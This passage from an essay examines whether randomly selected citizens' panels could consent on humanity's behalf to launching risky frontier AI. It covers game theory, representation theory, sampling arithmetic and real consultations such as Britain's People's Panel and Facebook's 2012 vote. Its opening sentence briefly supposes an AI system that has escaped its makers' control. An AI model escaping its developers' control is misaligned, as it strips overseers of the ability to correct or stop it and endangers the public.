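The emergency rule fits a different decision about AI much better. Suppose a system had already escaped its makers' control, and engineers had an hour to try a countermeasure that might kill many people. Nobody could consult the public in time, doing nothing would be extremely dangerous, and the countermeasure would be meant to benefit the people it endangered. Officials could reasonably go ahead without consent, particularly if they had published their plans and consulted people about them years before. A company deciding whether to launch a new system can't justify skipping consent in this way, because it can leave the system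 switched off while it asks.

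## Consent through a random sample: the proposal for a global assembly on frontier AI

A company that leaves a new system switched off while it asks for consent still needs a way to ask eight billion people. It could ask 1,000 of them, chosen by lot, within a few months. In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, made a roughly similar proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). They call for a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI, one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

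### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's essay appeared eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress and promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, much like the access an employee has. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours. Landemore and Tang don't expect agreement among chief executives to stop the race. The American and Chinese governments each fear that holding back would give the other an advantage, and American companies use that fear as their main argument against binding rules.

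Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he doubts the others. The stag represents a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country can gain by racing ahead.

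How much a company must trust its rivals before it holds back depends on the payoffs. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both hold back, a company that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a company that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other company holds back, holding back yields 4 × *p* on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 75%. With five rivals who all have to hold back, a company must be about 94% sure of each, since 0.944⁵ is about 0.75. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the others do, so trust makes no difference.

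Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance rather than coercion, which requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. Outside evaluators could verify whether a company is keeping to its pace. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that answered to neither side would be easier to believe and could set the thresholds itself, though its members would still depend on the evaluators for the facts.

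The comparison works only if the companies would rather slow down together than have a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang think slowing down together would be better for the companies, because a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.01%, as Yann LeCun does, would probably prefer the lead. So would a government that expects the winner to dominate its rivals for decades. For them the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and stopping it would take penalties as well as a credible witness.

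Even if the comparison is right, only companies and governments take part in the hunt. They could all slow to half speed, confirm that the others had done the same, and then launch a superintelligence with a 5% chance of killing everyone. They would have the assurance they wanted, but a farmer in Malawi still wouldn't have agreed to the risk. An assembly that included people like him might help with that, but we would need a reason other than trust between rivals to count the assembly's answer as his.

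### Earlier plans

Landemore and Tang had already called for a global assembly three years earlier, with the researcher Andrew Sorota. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed that the assembly agree on the boundaries of AI and draft a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would turn these into policies for their own countries. The United Nations would commission the process, but separate groups, including leaders in AI, would design and run it. The 2026 version requires independence from the leading AI companies.

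Early in 2024, Landemore and the democracy campaigner Rich Wilson repeated a bolder idea in Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*. They suggested that an assembly with members from around the world could replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That board was supposed to control the company, so an assembly that replaced it might have been able to stop a release.

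Landemore gave a more detailed plan in August 2026, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026). It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft that leaves regional disagreements visible.
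2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

She would start with the chatbots because no government has had two-way contact with so many people at once. She admits that a draft based on their users' answers would have "limited legitimacy" and that the models might distort it. That risk arises because The Economist found that the models' apparent values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. A chatbot consultation would also leave out the farmer in Malawi. In *Conversation with OpenAI*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, one of the OpenAI participants raised this problem with Tang, noting that the technology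 might affect people who never use it.

The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. She thinks people are owed "a say" in what AI does to them. This is less than consent, because people can have a say in a decision without having the power to stop it.

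Neither the 2023 article nor the August essay claims that an assembly could consent for anyone. In October, Landemore discussed why decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left solely to politicians, experts and companies on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The next day Lawfare published *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Tang. In his introduction, Frazier says that polls give only broad indications of how people judge competing proposals. People can have good reasons for wanting wider participation and better evidence without thinking that a panel can waive anyone's claim not to be endangered. To show that a panel can, they would need a theory of how it represents everyone else.

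### Three ways to speak for other people

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses in which one person can represent another. One of them, which she traced to Thomas Hobbes, is authorisation. If a woman gives her brother power of attorney to sell her house, his signature binds her as if she had signed herself. A panel could give proxy consent in this sense only for the people who had authorised it, and choosing its members by lottery doesn't by itself give it that authority.

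The UN could commission the assembly, but the UN's authority comes from governments, some of them unelected. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore proposes a more direct source of authority, arguing that a body chosen by lottery can become legitimate if a majority votes to authorise it. A world referendum on creating the assembly would be an improvement. But a woman who voted against creating it would not have authorised it to accept a risk to her life, so its approval would be at most a legitimate decision, not her consent.

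Representation can also be based on resemblance. On this view, the best people to represent the public are those who are like the public in some important way. Pitkin called this descriptive representation and had elected parliaments in mind, but *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* applies her account to panels chosen by lot. The essay suggests that this view especially appeals to engineers, both the sincere and the self-interested.

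The philosopher Philip Pettit explains how a panel could represent people by resembling them. He distinguishes responsive from indicative representatives. An elected politician is responsive if she supports a policy because her voters want it. A panel member chosen by lot is indicative because her support suggests that people like her would support it too. If 80 of 100 members accept a risk, that is evidence about whether the rest of us would accept it, and it can support a claim of hypothetical consent.

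Pitkin saw a weakness in representation by resemblance, because people can answer for what they do but not for being typical. A member who votes as she honestly thinks has done all that Pettit's account requires, and she owes the farmer no explanation. A proxy with a duty to him must at least consider whether he would want something else.

The political scientist James Fishkin offers a third basis with his deliberative polls, first held in Britain in 1994. A random sample answers a questionnaire and then spends a weekend reading balanced material, talking in small groups and questioning rival experts. At the end, members answer the questionnaire again in private, without having to agree on anything. Fishkin takes the second set of answers to show what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity.

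The panel's answers support hypothetical consent better than Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy could. Nobody has to guess what an informed person would say about the risk, because real people have heard the evidence and answered, and they can consider their grandchildren as well as themselves. But for everyone else, the answers indicate only what they would think if they had also spent a weekend hearing the evidence, which they have not.

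Panel members who can refuse may give actual, informed consent for themselves. Community consent would require humanity to have adopted selection by lottery as its own way of making decisions, just as Bana decided through its chief and council. No such custom exists, though a few decades of successful global assemblies might create one.

### How many people a panel could miss

For an evenly divided panel, the standard error of a simple random sample of *n* people is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). With 100 members, that is 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10 points. A 50–50 split would therefore be compatible with 40% to 60% support in the population. With 1,000 members, the margin falls to about 3 points.

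The same formula wrongly gives a margin of zero if every member approves. A better method is to calculate how likely a unanimous vote would be if a share *q* of the world would refuse. For 100 randomly chosen people, that probability is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. It is 37% when *q* is 1%, so a panel of 100 would miss 80 million objectors more than a third of the time. It falls to 5% when *q* is about 3%, so a unanimous vote rules out only refusal rates above about 3% at 95% confidence.

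| Members, all approving | Share who could still refuse | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 240 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.4 million |

A panel of 100 could be unanimous even if 240 million people worldwide would refuse, which is more than the population of Brazil. To be 95% sure that nobody would refuse, organisers would have to question 95% of humanity, because a single objector would then have a 5% chance of being left out.

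Tang told OpenAI that sortition gives a consensus that is "provably scale-free", since panels of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same thing. This is a fair point about percentages, since a panel of 1,000 measures opinion in India almost as precisely as in Iceland. But consent depends on individuals, and the number who would refuse grows with the population. If 2% would refuse, that is about 8,000 people in Iceland and 160 million in the world.

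Suppose 850 members of a 1,000-person panel accept a launch and 150 refuse, and the panel has no sampling error, so exactly 85% of humanity would accept after the same hearings. The company would then know that 1.2 billion people would refuse, and it could no longer claim ignorance, as it could before the panel met. A launch would still expose all of those people to the risk.

The other 6.8 billion people haven't consented through the panel either. They would say yes, but nobody has asked any of them except the 850 on the panel. The driver on the mountain pass may be certain that his neighbour would accept a lift in his car with the bad brakes, but he still has to ask her before he sets off with her asleep in the back.

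### People who don't answer the invitation

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone invited accepts. Suppose only 5% do, as in the earlier example of 500 volunteers from 10,000 households, and 90% of the panel approves the launch. If nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, true support could be anywhere from 4.5%, if they all oppose the launch, to 99.5%, if they all support it.

The real bias is probably much smaller, but even a modest one matters. Suppose 30% of people would refuse the risk, and they are half as likely as the others to accept an invitation (3% compared with 6%), perhaps because they distrust official exercises. Then 10,000 invitations would produce 90 volunteers who would refuse the risk and 420 who wouldn't, so refusers would make up 18% of the volunteers instead of 30%. A larger panel would only measure the 18% more precisely. The bias could also run the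 other way, since people who are frightened of AI may be the most eager to attend.

Tang's solution is to draw perhaps a hundred times as many names as the panel needs. When someone declines, organisers replace them with a person in a statistically similar situation. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs records Tang's view that this can be done "very reliably". But like the quotas, this kind of replacement can't correct for anything nobody has measured, such as people's attitude to risk.

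Replacing people who decline is a more basic mistake when the aim is consent. A woman may ignore the invitation because she thinks no panel has the right to decide whether to risk her life. If organisers give her seat to a willing woman of the same age from the same town, they may still get a good estimate of the town's opinion. But the second woman can't consent for the first, just as one patient can't sign a consent form for a similar patient who has refused surgery.

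A global panel would be less precise than the table implies for other reasons too. No register lists everyone on Earth, so organisers would probably draw places first and then people within them. If 1,000 members came from 100 places, ten from each, and the opinions of people from the same place had a correlation of 0.1, the panel would be only as informative as about 530 people drawn individually (1,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.1). Members also influence one another once they start talking, and one persuasive member or poor facilitator can sway a whole group. The standard formula doesn't account for this influence. Organisers could hold several separate panels, with different facilitators and speakers, and see whether they agreed.

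Giving up the lottery would make the estimate of public approval worse. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes several models for global deliberation on AI, including digital platforms that recruit participants openly and a network of partners who hold local dialogues and contribute to a global report. These could reach far more people than an assembly and might produce better ideas. But when participants choose themselves, the number who approve is very weak evidence of how many other people would.

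### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a different objection to panels, which would apply even if everyone invited came. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that defenders of panels praise them both for resembling the public and for improving their members' opinions through learning and discussion. But the more discussion changes members' minds, the less their conclusions resemble what the public thinks.

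Suppose 60% of humanity opposes a launch. When the panel first meets, 60% of its members oppose it too, but after four weekends of hearings 70% are in favour. A teacher in Lagos who still opposes the launch learns that many people like her have changed their minds. She doesn't know whether she would have joined them or stayed with the 30% who aren't in favour. If she studies the evidence and is persuaded, she can agree for herself. Otherwise, she has to accept the decision of strangers she didn't choose and can't remove, for reasons she hasn't examined. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government.

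It is also incompatible with informed consent, because the teacher does not learn what the panel learns. Patients sometimes tell a surgeon that they would rather not hear the details and trust him to decide. That can be reasonable, but those patients have chosen whom to trust and what to leave to him, and the teacher has chosen neither.

Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extended the criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), which opposes replacing elected legislatures with bodies chosen by lot. Supporters of the lottery say it treats people equally because everyone has the same chance of a seat. Lafont and Urbinati reply that the same chance does not give people equal power, because a lottery gives a few people a great deal of power and everyone else none, whereas in an election every citizen has a vote, however small its effect. If a global assembly drew 1,000 new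 members every year from 5.6 billion adults, a person's chance of serving at some point in 60 years of adult life would be about one in 93,000.

Lafont and Urbinati object only to panels that decide in the public's place, not to those that advise it or provoke debate. *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that much research on AI and democracy concentrates on sortition and deliberation. It recommends more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A panel usually disbands once it has reported, while a trade union or a campaign group can go on objecting for years.

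The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, one of the main defenders of government by lottery, thinks its critics overrate elections. *Against Elections* (2014) argues that most voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account, while well-organised interests know a great deal and use it to their advantage. Guerrero would replace a general legislature with many smaller ones, each with about 300 members chosen by lottery to deal with a single issue for three years. Members would have time to learn the subject and would not need campaign money from the industries they regulate.

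This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks elections avoid blind deference, since few Americans could say how their own senator has voted on AI. The argument is a good reason to let a panel make some decisions that a parliament now makes. But it puts the panel on the same level as a parliament, which doesn't have each citizen's consent to an extinction-level risk either. Voters can also dismiss a parliament, even if they seldom use that power wisely.

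Landemore replies that people outside an assembly need not defer to it blindly. In *Open Democracy* she wants them to be able to submit proposals, follow the debates and demand a referendum. Tang described a similar division of work in Taiwan, where people not chosen in the lottery can help set the agenda online and the panel then builds a consensus. If hearings and evaluators' reports were published, the teacher could find out what had changed the members' minds. She would probably have more reason to trust the result, but she could reject it for a good reason and still be exposed to the risk.

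In her August essay, Landemore uses history to defend starting with an imperfect process. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the documents. That is a fair defence of a draft statement about what AI should never do, since people can revise it. But it doesn't work for permission to launch a superintelligence, because those left out of the decision might not live to correct it.

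### Supermajorities, referendums and refusals

One remedy is to require more than a simple majority of the panel. DemocracyNext hopes that deliberation can find common ground and produce a clear political mandate, and a high threshold would keep a narrow majority from being treated as one. It also guards against sampling error, especially if the panel is large. If 75% of the population would approve a launch, a random panel of 100 would still reach an 80% threshold about 15% of the time, but a panel of 1,000 would almost never do so. A supermajority still exposes people who disagree to the risk, and at exactly 80% support worldwide they would number 1.6 billion.

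A unanimity rule would often be stricter for a panel of 100. If 5% of the world objected, the chance that at least one member objected would be over 99%. But if only one person in 1,000 objected, which is still eight million people, the panel would approve unanimously about 90% of the time. Whether those eight million could stop a launch would depend mostly on who happened to be drawn and how large the panel was. A lone objector would also face pressure from 99 colleagues who wanted to finish. A secret ballot would protect her only a little, because everyone would still know that somebody had voted no.

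A referendum after the panel reports would do more to reduce blind deference, because the public would make the decision and the panel would help it understand the issue. Landemore includes referendums in her third stage, and the Irish votes on marriage equality and abortion followed this pattern. If half of the world's 5.6 billion adults voted and 60% of them said yes, about 1.7 billion people would have actually accepted the risk, which is far more than the 850 panel members but only 21% of humanity.

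The most promising change is to let the panel refuse a launch but not approve one. Refusing requires less authority than approving, because it doesn't expose anyone to the new system. Review boards in ordinary medical research work in much the same way. They can reject a trial, but if they allow it, the researchers still need each patient's consent.

Such a panel might block a launch whenever at least 20 of its 100 members voted no. If 30% of humanity would refuse the risk, a random panel would block the launch about 99% of the time. If 10% would refuse, it would do so only about once in 500 tries. The rule would therefore catch widespread opposition without letting one eccentric member stop a launch. But 10% of humanity is 800 million people, so a company that got past the panel could not claim to have everyone's consent, though it would be tempted to announce that humanity had approved.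 It would still have to justify the risk to the people it endangered.

The panel could set a limit on acceptable risk before any company had a finished product to sell, as Kent wanted society to do in advance for hypothetically risky physics experiments. It would then need outside evaluators to estimate how dangerous a system was and report whether it stayed within the limit. The evaluators might disagree as widely as LeCun and Yudkowsky, so the panel would also have to decide what should happen when they couldn't agree on a figure. Waiting whenever experts seriously disagreed would be cautious, but some experts will probably always disagree, so this rule might amount to a permanent ban.

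Refusals can do harm too. The cancer patient with two years left would lose her only chance if a panel blocked a launch for three years, and she, like the farmer, never authorised the panel. If doing nothing were as dangerous as ignoring an asteroid, a wrong refusal could kill everyone. The case for a one-sided power therefore depends on postponing the launch doing only tolerable harm. It would help if each refusal lapsed after a year unless a newly drawn panel renewed it, so that neither an unlucky draw nor a few determined members could block the technology permanently.

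The panel's refusal also has to stop the launch. A global panel can't enforce its own decision, so the countries where the leading companies work would have to do so by law. Landemore's plan relies on softer penalties for governments that reject the global constitution, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable terms for buying chips. These penalties might worry a country that imports its chips and models, but they would worry the United States much less, because many of the leading companies and much of the safety research are already there.

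## Panels that cannot say no: public exercises without a veto

Panels with the power to block a launch have been proposed, but none exists yet. Governments, charities and companies that consult the public about technology usually collect opinions and then decide for themselves. Consultation may well improve their decisions, but whether anyone has consented depends on what the organisers would have done if people had said no.

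### Refusals that count

In *Women and Consent* (1980), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that people can't consent to something unless they can really refuse it or later change their minds. She thought other theorists tended to forget this and to count habit, silence and even submission as consent. Marriage was one of her main examples. Until 1991, English law treated a woman who married as having permanently agreed to sex with her husband, so he could not be guilty of raping her. Because the law let him have sex with her whether or not she was willing on a particular night, her willingness could not have been what gave him permission.

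A yes can count as consent only if someone had a duty to obey a no. Pateman's condition may seem too demanding when a patient gladly agrees to an operation that her surgeon secretly meant to perform whatever she said. Most of us would say that she consented and that he is a dangerous man. But he had asked for her permission, and the law required him to obey a refusal. The organisers of an advisory panel don't ask for permission, and nobody has a duty to act on a no, however firmly its members say it. In practice, people also need some assurance that a refusal would be obeyed, because a duty doesn't protect them if everyone ignores it. The timing matters too, which is why the standard for Indigenous peoples requires "prior" consent.

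Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, ranked public exercises by how much power they give people. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) has eight rungs, which she put into three groups. From the bottom up, they are:

- manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" the participants
- informing, consultation and placation, in which people can hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide
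- partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which people can bargain with officials or overrule them.

Arnstein called the middle group tokenism. She placed a citizens' veto on the seventh rung, delegated power. Her examples came from American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, where she had seen officials use consultation to claim they had considered every side, although only some benefited.

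The ladder measures how much power the participants have, but not whether they are the right people to have it. Eleven strangers with a veto over British AI policy would rank near the top, even though everyone else in Britain would have no more say than before.

### Citizenwashing

Officials can gain from holding a panel even if it has no power, because they can say that ordinary people took part. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, call this citizenwashing. They observed a 2023 panel on virtual worlds and a 2024 panel on AI that Belgium organised during its presidency of the EU's Council. The organisers presented both as a voice for everyday citizens. The panels' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy, such as investing in new technology in partnership with private companies. Petit and Oleart argue that the largest technology companies had shaped that policy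 through lobbying, and that the panels then made it look democratic.

They accept that a panel does nothing wrong by agreeing with the government, since its members may hear the evidence and sincerely conclude that the government is right. Their case rests on how the organisers framed the subject and ran the sessions, which included demonstrations like those at a trade show. Another observer might have seen the demonstrations as a harmless way to introduce unfamiliar technology. But the dates give the charge some support. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the main European law on the subject, in December 2023, and the AI panel first met on 24 February 2024, too late for its members to secure a very different law.

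*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues more broadly that a democracy is legitimate only if citizens actively demand justifications from those in power. A panel that serves the authorities can hinder this. The farmer in Malawi, for instance, might find it harder to demand a justification from an AI company if the company could reply that people like him had already discussed the matter.

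### Eleven people at the AI Fringe

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, convened a People's Panel on AI to follow it. Its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) lists a planned size of 12 members, and 11 took part. The Sortition Foundation chose them at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and familiarity with AI, among other things. But a panel of 11 is so small that even a perfect lottery would leave out a view held by a tenth of the population about 31% of the time.

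The members spent four days attending the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the summit, and talking to experts. They also tried out AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. According to Tennison and Davies in *Let's give people power over AI*, the organisers asked the members to summarise what they had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in future decisions, and make recommendations. These tasks didn't include deciding whether companies should build more powerful models, or how much risk of extinction would be acceptable.

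Most members were afraid of AI at the start. Tennison and Davies found that they grew more hopeful as they learned the limits of existing systems, such as ChatGPT's inability to answer questions about that day's weather. This may have been a sensible reaction to the chatbots of 2023, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a superintelligence, which would not have those limits.

The panel made seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI with citizens on it and a British system that "places citizens at the heart of decision making". In the report the AI Fringe published afterwards, one member said, "We need to say, no that's gone too far."

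The panel could say no, but this would have had no effect. The government hadn't commissioned the panel, and the Fringe was separate from the summit. If all 11 members had told the companies to stop, neither the companies nor the government would have broken any promise by carrying on. Contributors from industry wrote in the same report that everyday effects shape people's opinions more because existential risks "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence", which was also true of the panel.

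The bulletin had promised the panel's "verdict on AI", and members compared their work to jury service. But a judge has to release a defendant whom an English jury finds not guilty, whereas nobody had to act on the panel's conclusions. The organisers were more careful in their contribution to the AI Fringe report, where they wrote that no single group can speak for the whole public.

### California's questionnaire

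The next exercise began on 7 May 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's programme for online public deliberation, to every resident for the first time. The programme asked people how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and what the state should do about it (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). California is home to 33 of the top 50 privately held AI companies, so its laws can reach many of them directly.

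The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and smaller discussion groups followed. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains that people who filled in the questionnaire could ask to join these groups, so the groups were also made up of volunteers. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants, fewer than one in 10,000 residents.

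Newsom announced the results on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and making rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

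At the launch, Newsom said that Californians would be "participants in decision-making", but his office promised only that their answers would inform and guide the state's policy leaders. If all 2,700 participants had asked for a ban on frontier AI, the published procedure would have required officials only to review the request for its "potential to inform actionable change".

The timing also limited what the report could achieve. It covered what Californians thought about AI and work, and it came out 13 days after Newsom's 30 September deadline to act on bills from his final scheduled legislative session. On the day of the deadline, he signed several bills that protect workers from AI, including limits on using it to fire people, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). His staff may have told him the findings earlier, but unions and employers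 couldn't cite the published report while he was deciding. It may have more influence on the next governor, who won't have to follow it either.

### Facebook's 30% rule

Unlike the People's Panel and the Californians, Facebook's users once had the power, at least on paper, to bind the company by a vote. In 2009 the company promised to hold a vote on any change to its privacy rules that attracted more than 7,000 substantive comments. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) reports that the company pledged to be bound by the result if more than 30% of active users voted. Late in 2012 Facebook proposed to share data with Instagram, which it had just bought, to loosen users' control over who could message them, and to abolish the voting system. Users had seven days to vote on the whole package.

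Schrage, then a Facebook vice president, reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that 668,872 people voted and 589,141 of them (88%) wanted to keep the old rules. An external auditor confirmed the result. But Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed over 300 million votes, about 450 times the number cast. Facebook treated the vote as advice and adopted the changes, including the one that ended voting.

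The rule set a minimum for turnout, not for opposition. With exactly a billion users, 299 million votes against the changes and none in favour would not have stopped Facebook, but 151 million against and 150 million in favour would have. People who liked the changes could therefore help them most by not voting. Facebook in effect treated everyone who didn't vote as leaving the decision to the company.

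Critics thought the company had planned it that way. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* called an earlier vote, in June 2012, "a farce", partly because Facebook notified only the two million or so users who had "liked" its governance page. By the day before that vote closed, 290,000 people had taken part. The company publicised the December vote much more widely, through emails and news feeds. Turnout roughly doubled but was still under 0.1%, so better publicity alone was never likely to raise it to the 30% threshold.

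A minimum turnout is easy to defend in principle, since fewer than one user in 1,000 voted and it would be strange to let this self-selected group decide for a billion others. But neither their votes nor everyone else's silence is good evidence of what users as a whole wanted. Facebook would have done better to draw 1,000 users by lottery and promise to follow their decision. Some would have declined to take part, but the result would not have depended on persuading 300 million people to vote on a privacy policy.

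Facebook's users also had a veto only because the company gave them one, and the company could take it away by following its own rules. An AI company could likewise give a panel a veto over new models and withdraw it just before the most dangerous launch.

### Public influence over AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support. These participants had more effect than the People's Panel, because their answers changed how a model behaved. But they were asked only about a chatbot's principles, so a participant who thought Anthropic shouldn't build chatbots had no useful way to say so.

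The proposal to put a citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board would have gone much further, but more recent campaigns tend to ask for less. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data, wants to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. A government could pursue all three aims listed on its website (global dialogue, local action and collective intelligence) without giving a panel a veto.

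### How outsiders judge a panel's decision

A panel with no power over a decision may still change how other people see it. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested this on 3,102 people in Belgium ("minipublic" is the academic term for a citizen panel). Respondents read about an imaginary decision on transport policy. In some versions, the government decided without a panel. In others, it first convened one, then adopted all, some or none of its recommendations. Respondents then judged the government, the process and the outcome.

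A government that convened a panel and fully adopted its advice tended to get more support than one that never convened a panel, while a government that adopted none of the advice got less. This evidence suggests that officials who don't intend to adopt any of a panel's advice would get more support by not holding one.

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) studied how people respond to policy decisions they disagree with. They asked 1,309 people in Ireland for their views on a policy, then described a decision that went against those views. The descriptions varied in whether a panel had considered the issue, whether its recommendation prevailed, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Respondents thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, if a panel had taken part, but largely only when the panel's recommendation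 prevailed. It didn't matter whether politicians or voters had overruled the panel. Referendums increased acceptance considerably, with or without a panel.

Every respondent lost, so whenever a panel's recommendation prevailed, it was one the respondent disliked. Someone who opposes a launch might therefore object less if a panel had endorsed it. This is particularly so if she has little trust in politics, since Germann and colleagues found that such people accounted for the effect. That makes a panel valuable to a company that expects it to approve the launch. The panels in both experiments were only advisory, so the company might get this benefit without giving up any power.

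This is the best evidence for the charge of citizenwashing, although it concerns acceptance rather than consent. Someone who doesn't know that the panel had no power to stop the launch may also be accepting it for a bad reason.

Both experiments used short descriptions of imaginary government decisions, and people may react differently to a real company that endangers their lives. Van Dijk and Lefevere also note that earlier studies mostly found modest effects on the wider public. A useful follow-up would repeat the Irish experiment but tell half of the respondents that the panel could have vetoed the decision. If that half accepted the decision no more readily than the others, companies would have little reason to offer a veto.

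Governments often follow only part of a panel's advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 panels, in which about four in ten saw all their recommendations carried out, five in ten saw some and one in ten saw none. France's climate convention did worse, even though President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Germann and colleagues report that the government rejected 53% of them and weakened or otherwise altered another 37%.

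### The case for advisory panels

Advisory panels can still be useful. Members notice things that officials miss, and they can say what worries them without first organising a campaign. At a meeting in March 2024, four months after the People's Panel, Connected by Data (2024) said that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on discussions about policy. This is the organisers' own assessment, and discussions are easier to influence than decisions.

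Ireland's panels are a stronger example. They had no power to change the law, but their work led to the referendums that legalised same-sex marriage and abortion. The government didn't act on other proposals, such as a fixed term for parliament. Results like the two referendums may be unusual. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, a dissertation by Pfeffer (2026), includes a study of citizens' assemblies and climate policy. According to its title, assemblies can make climate policy more ambitious, "but it's been rare".

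The Belgian experiment suggests how a panel without legal power could still have some influence. If a government loses support by ignoring a panel, it has a reason to listen. Similar pressure helped the Saami Council stop Harvard's balloon flight. But such pressure works only on those who value the public's goodwill more than what they would have to give up. A company that expects a superintelligence to earn it trillions of dollars might accept a lot of bad publicity. It could also avoid the pressure by asking panels only questions where any answer would suit it.

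Advisory panels might also gain power over time. In 2004 British Columbia's government let a panel of citizens propose a new voting system and promised in advance to put the proposal to a referendum. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005, short of the 60% the government required. The panel could force a province-wide vote but couldn't change the law itself. A panel on AI with a similar power could force a public vote before a launch, provided the law kept the system switched off in the meantime.

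The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 99 people from government, business, universities and the wider public met in spring 2026 to discuss AI policy, and that the resulting report called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI in Britain. It also cites a survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A permanent assembly could at least check what happened to its earlier advice, whereas the People's Panel had to ask someone to keep it going. But a permanent assembly could still lose power, as Facebook's users did when they lost their vote after three years.

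Until a panel has a veto, its organisers can honestly say whom they asked, what they asked, how people answered and what changed as a result. Connected by Data can say that, after four days of learning about AI, 11 people wanted citizens to be central to decisions about it. Newsom can say that he invited every Californian to comment. If an advisory panel said yes to an AI company's launch, the company could fairly cite the answer as evidence of what the public might think, but not as consent from the public or even from the panel's members.

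The company could claim the members' consent only if it made their refusal binding before they met. Facebook's experience suggests a promise in the company's own policies would not be enough. A law that let a regulator or a court stop the launch would be much more convincing.
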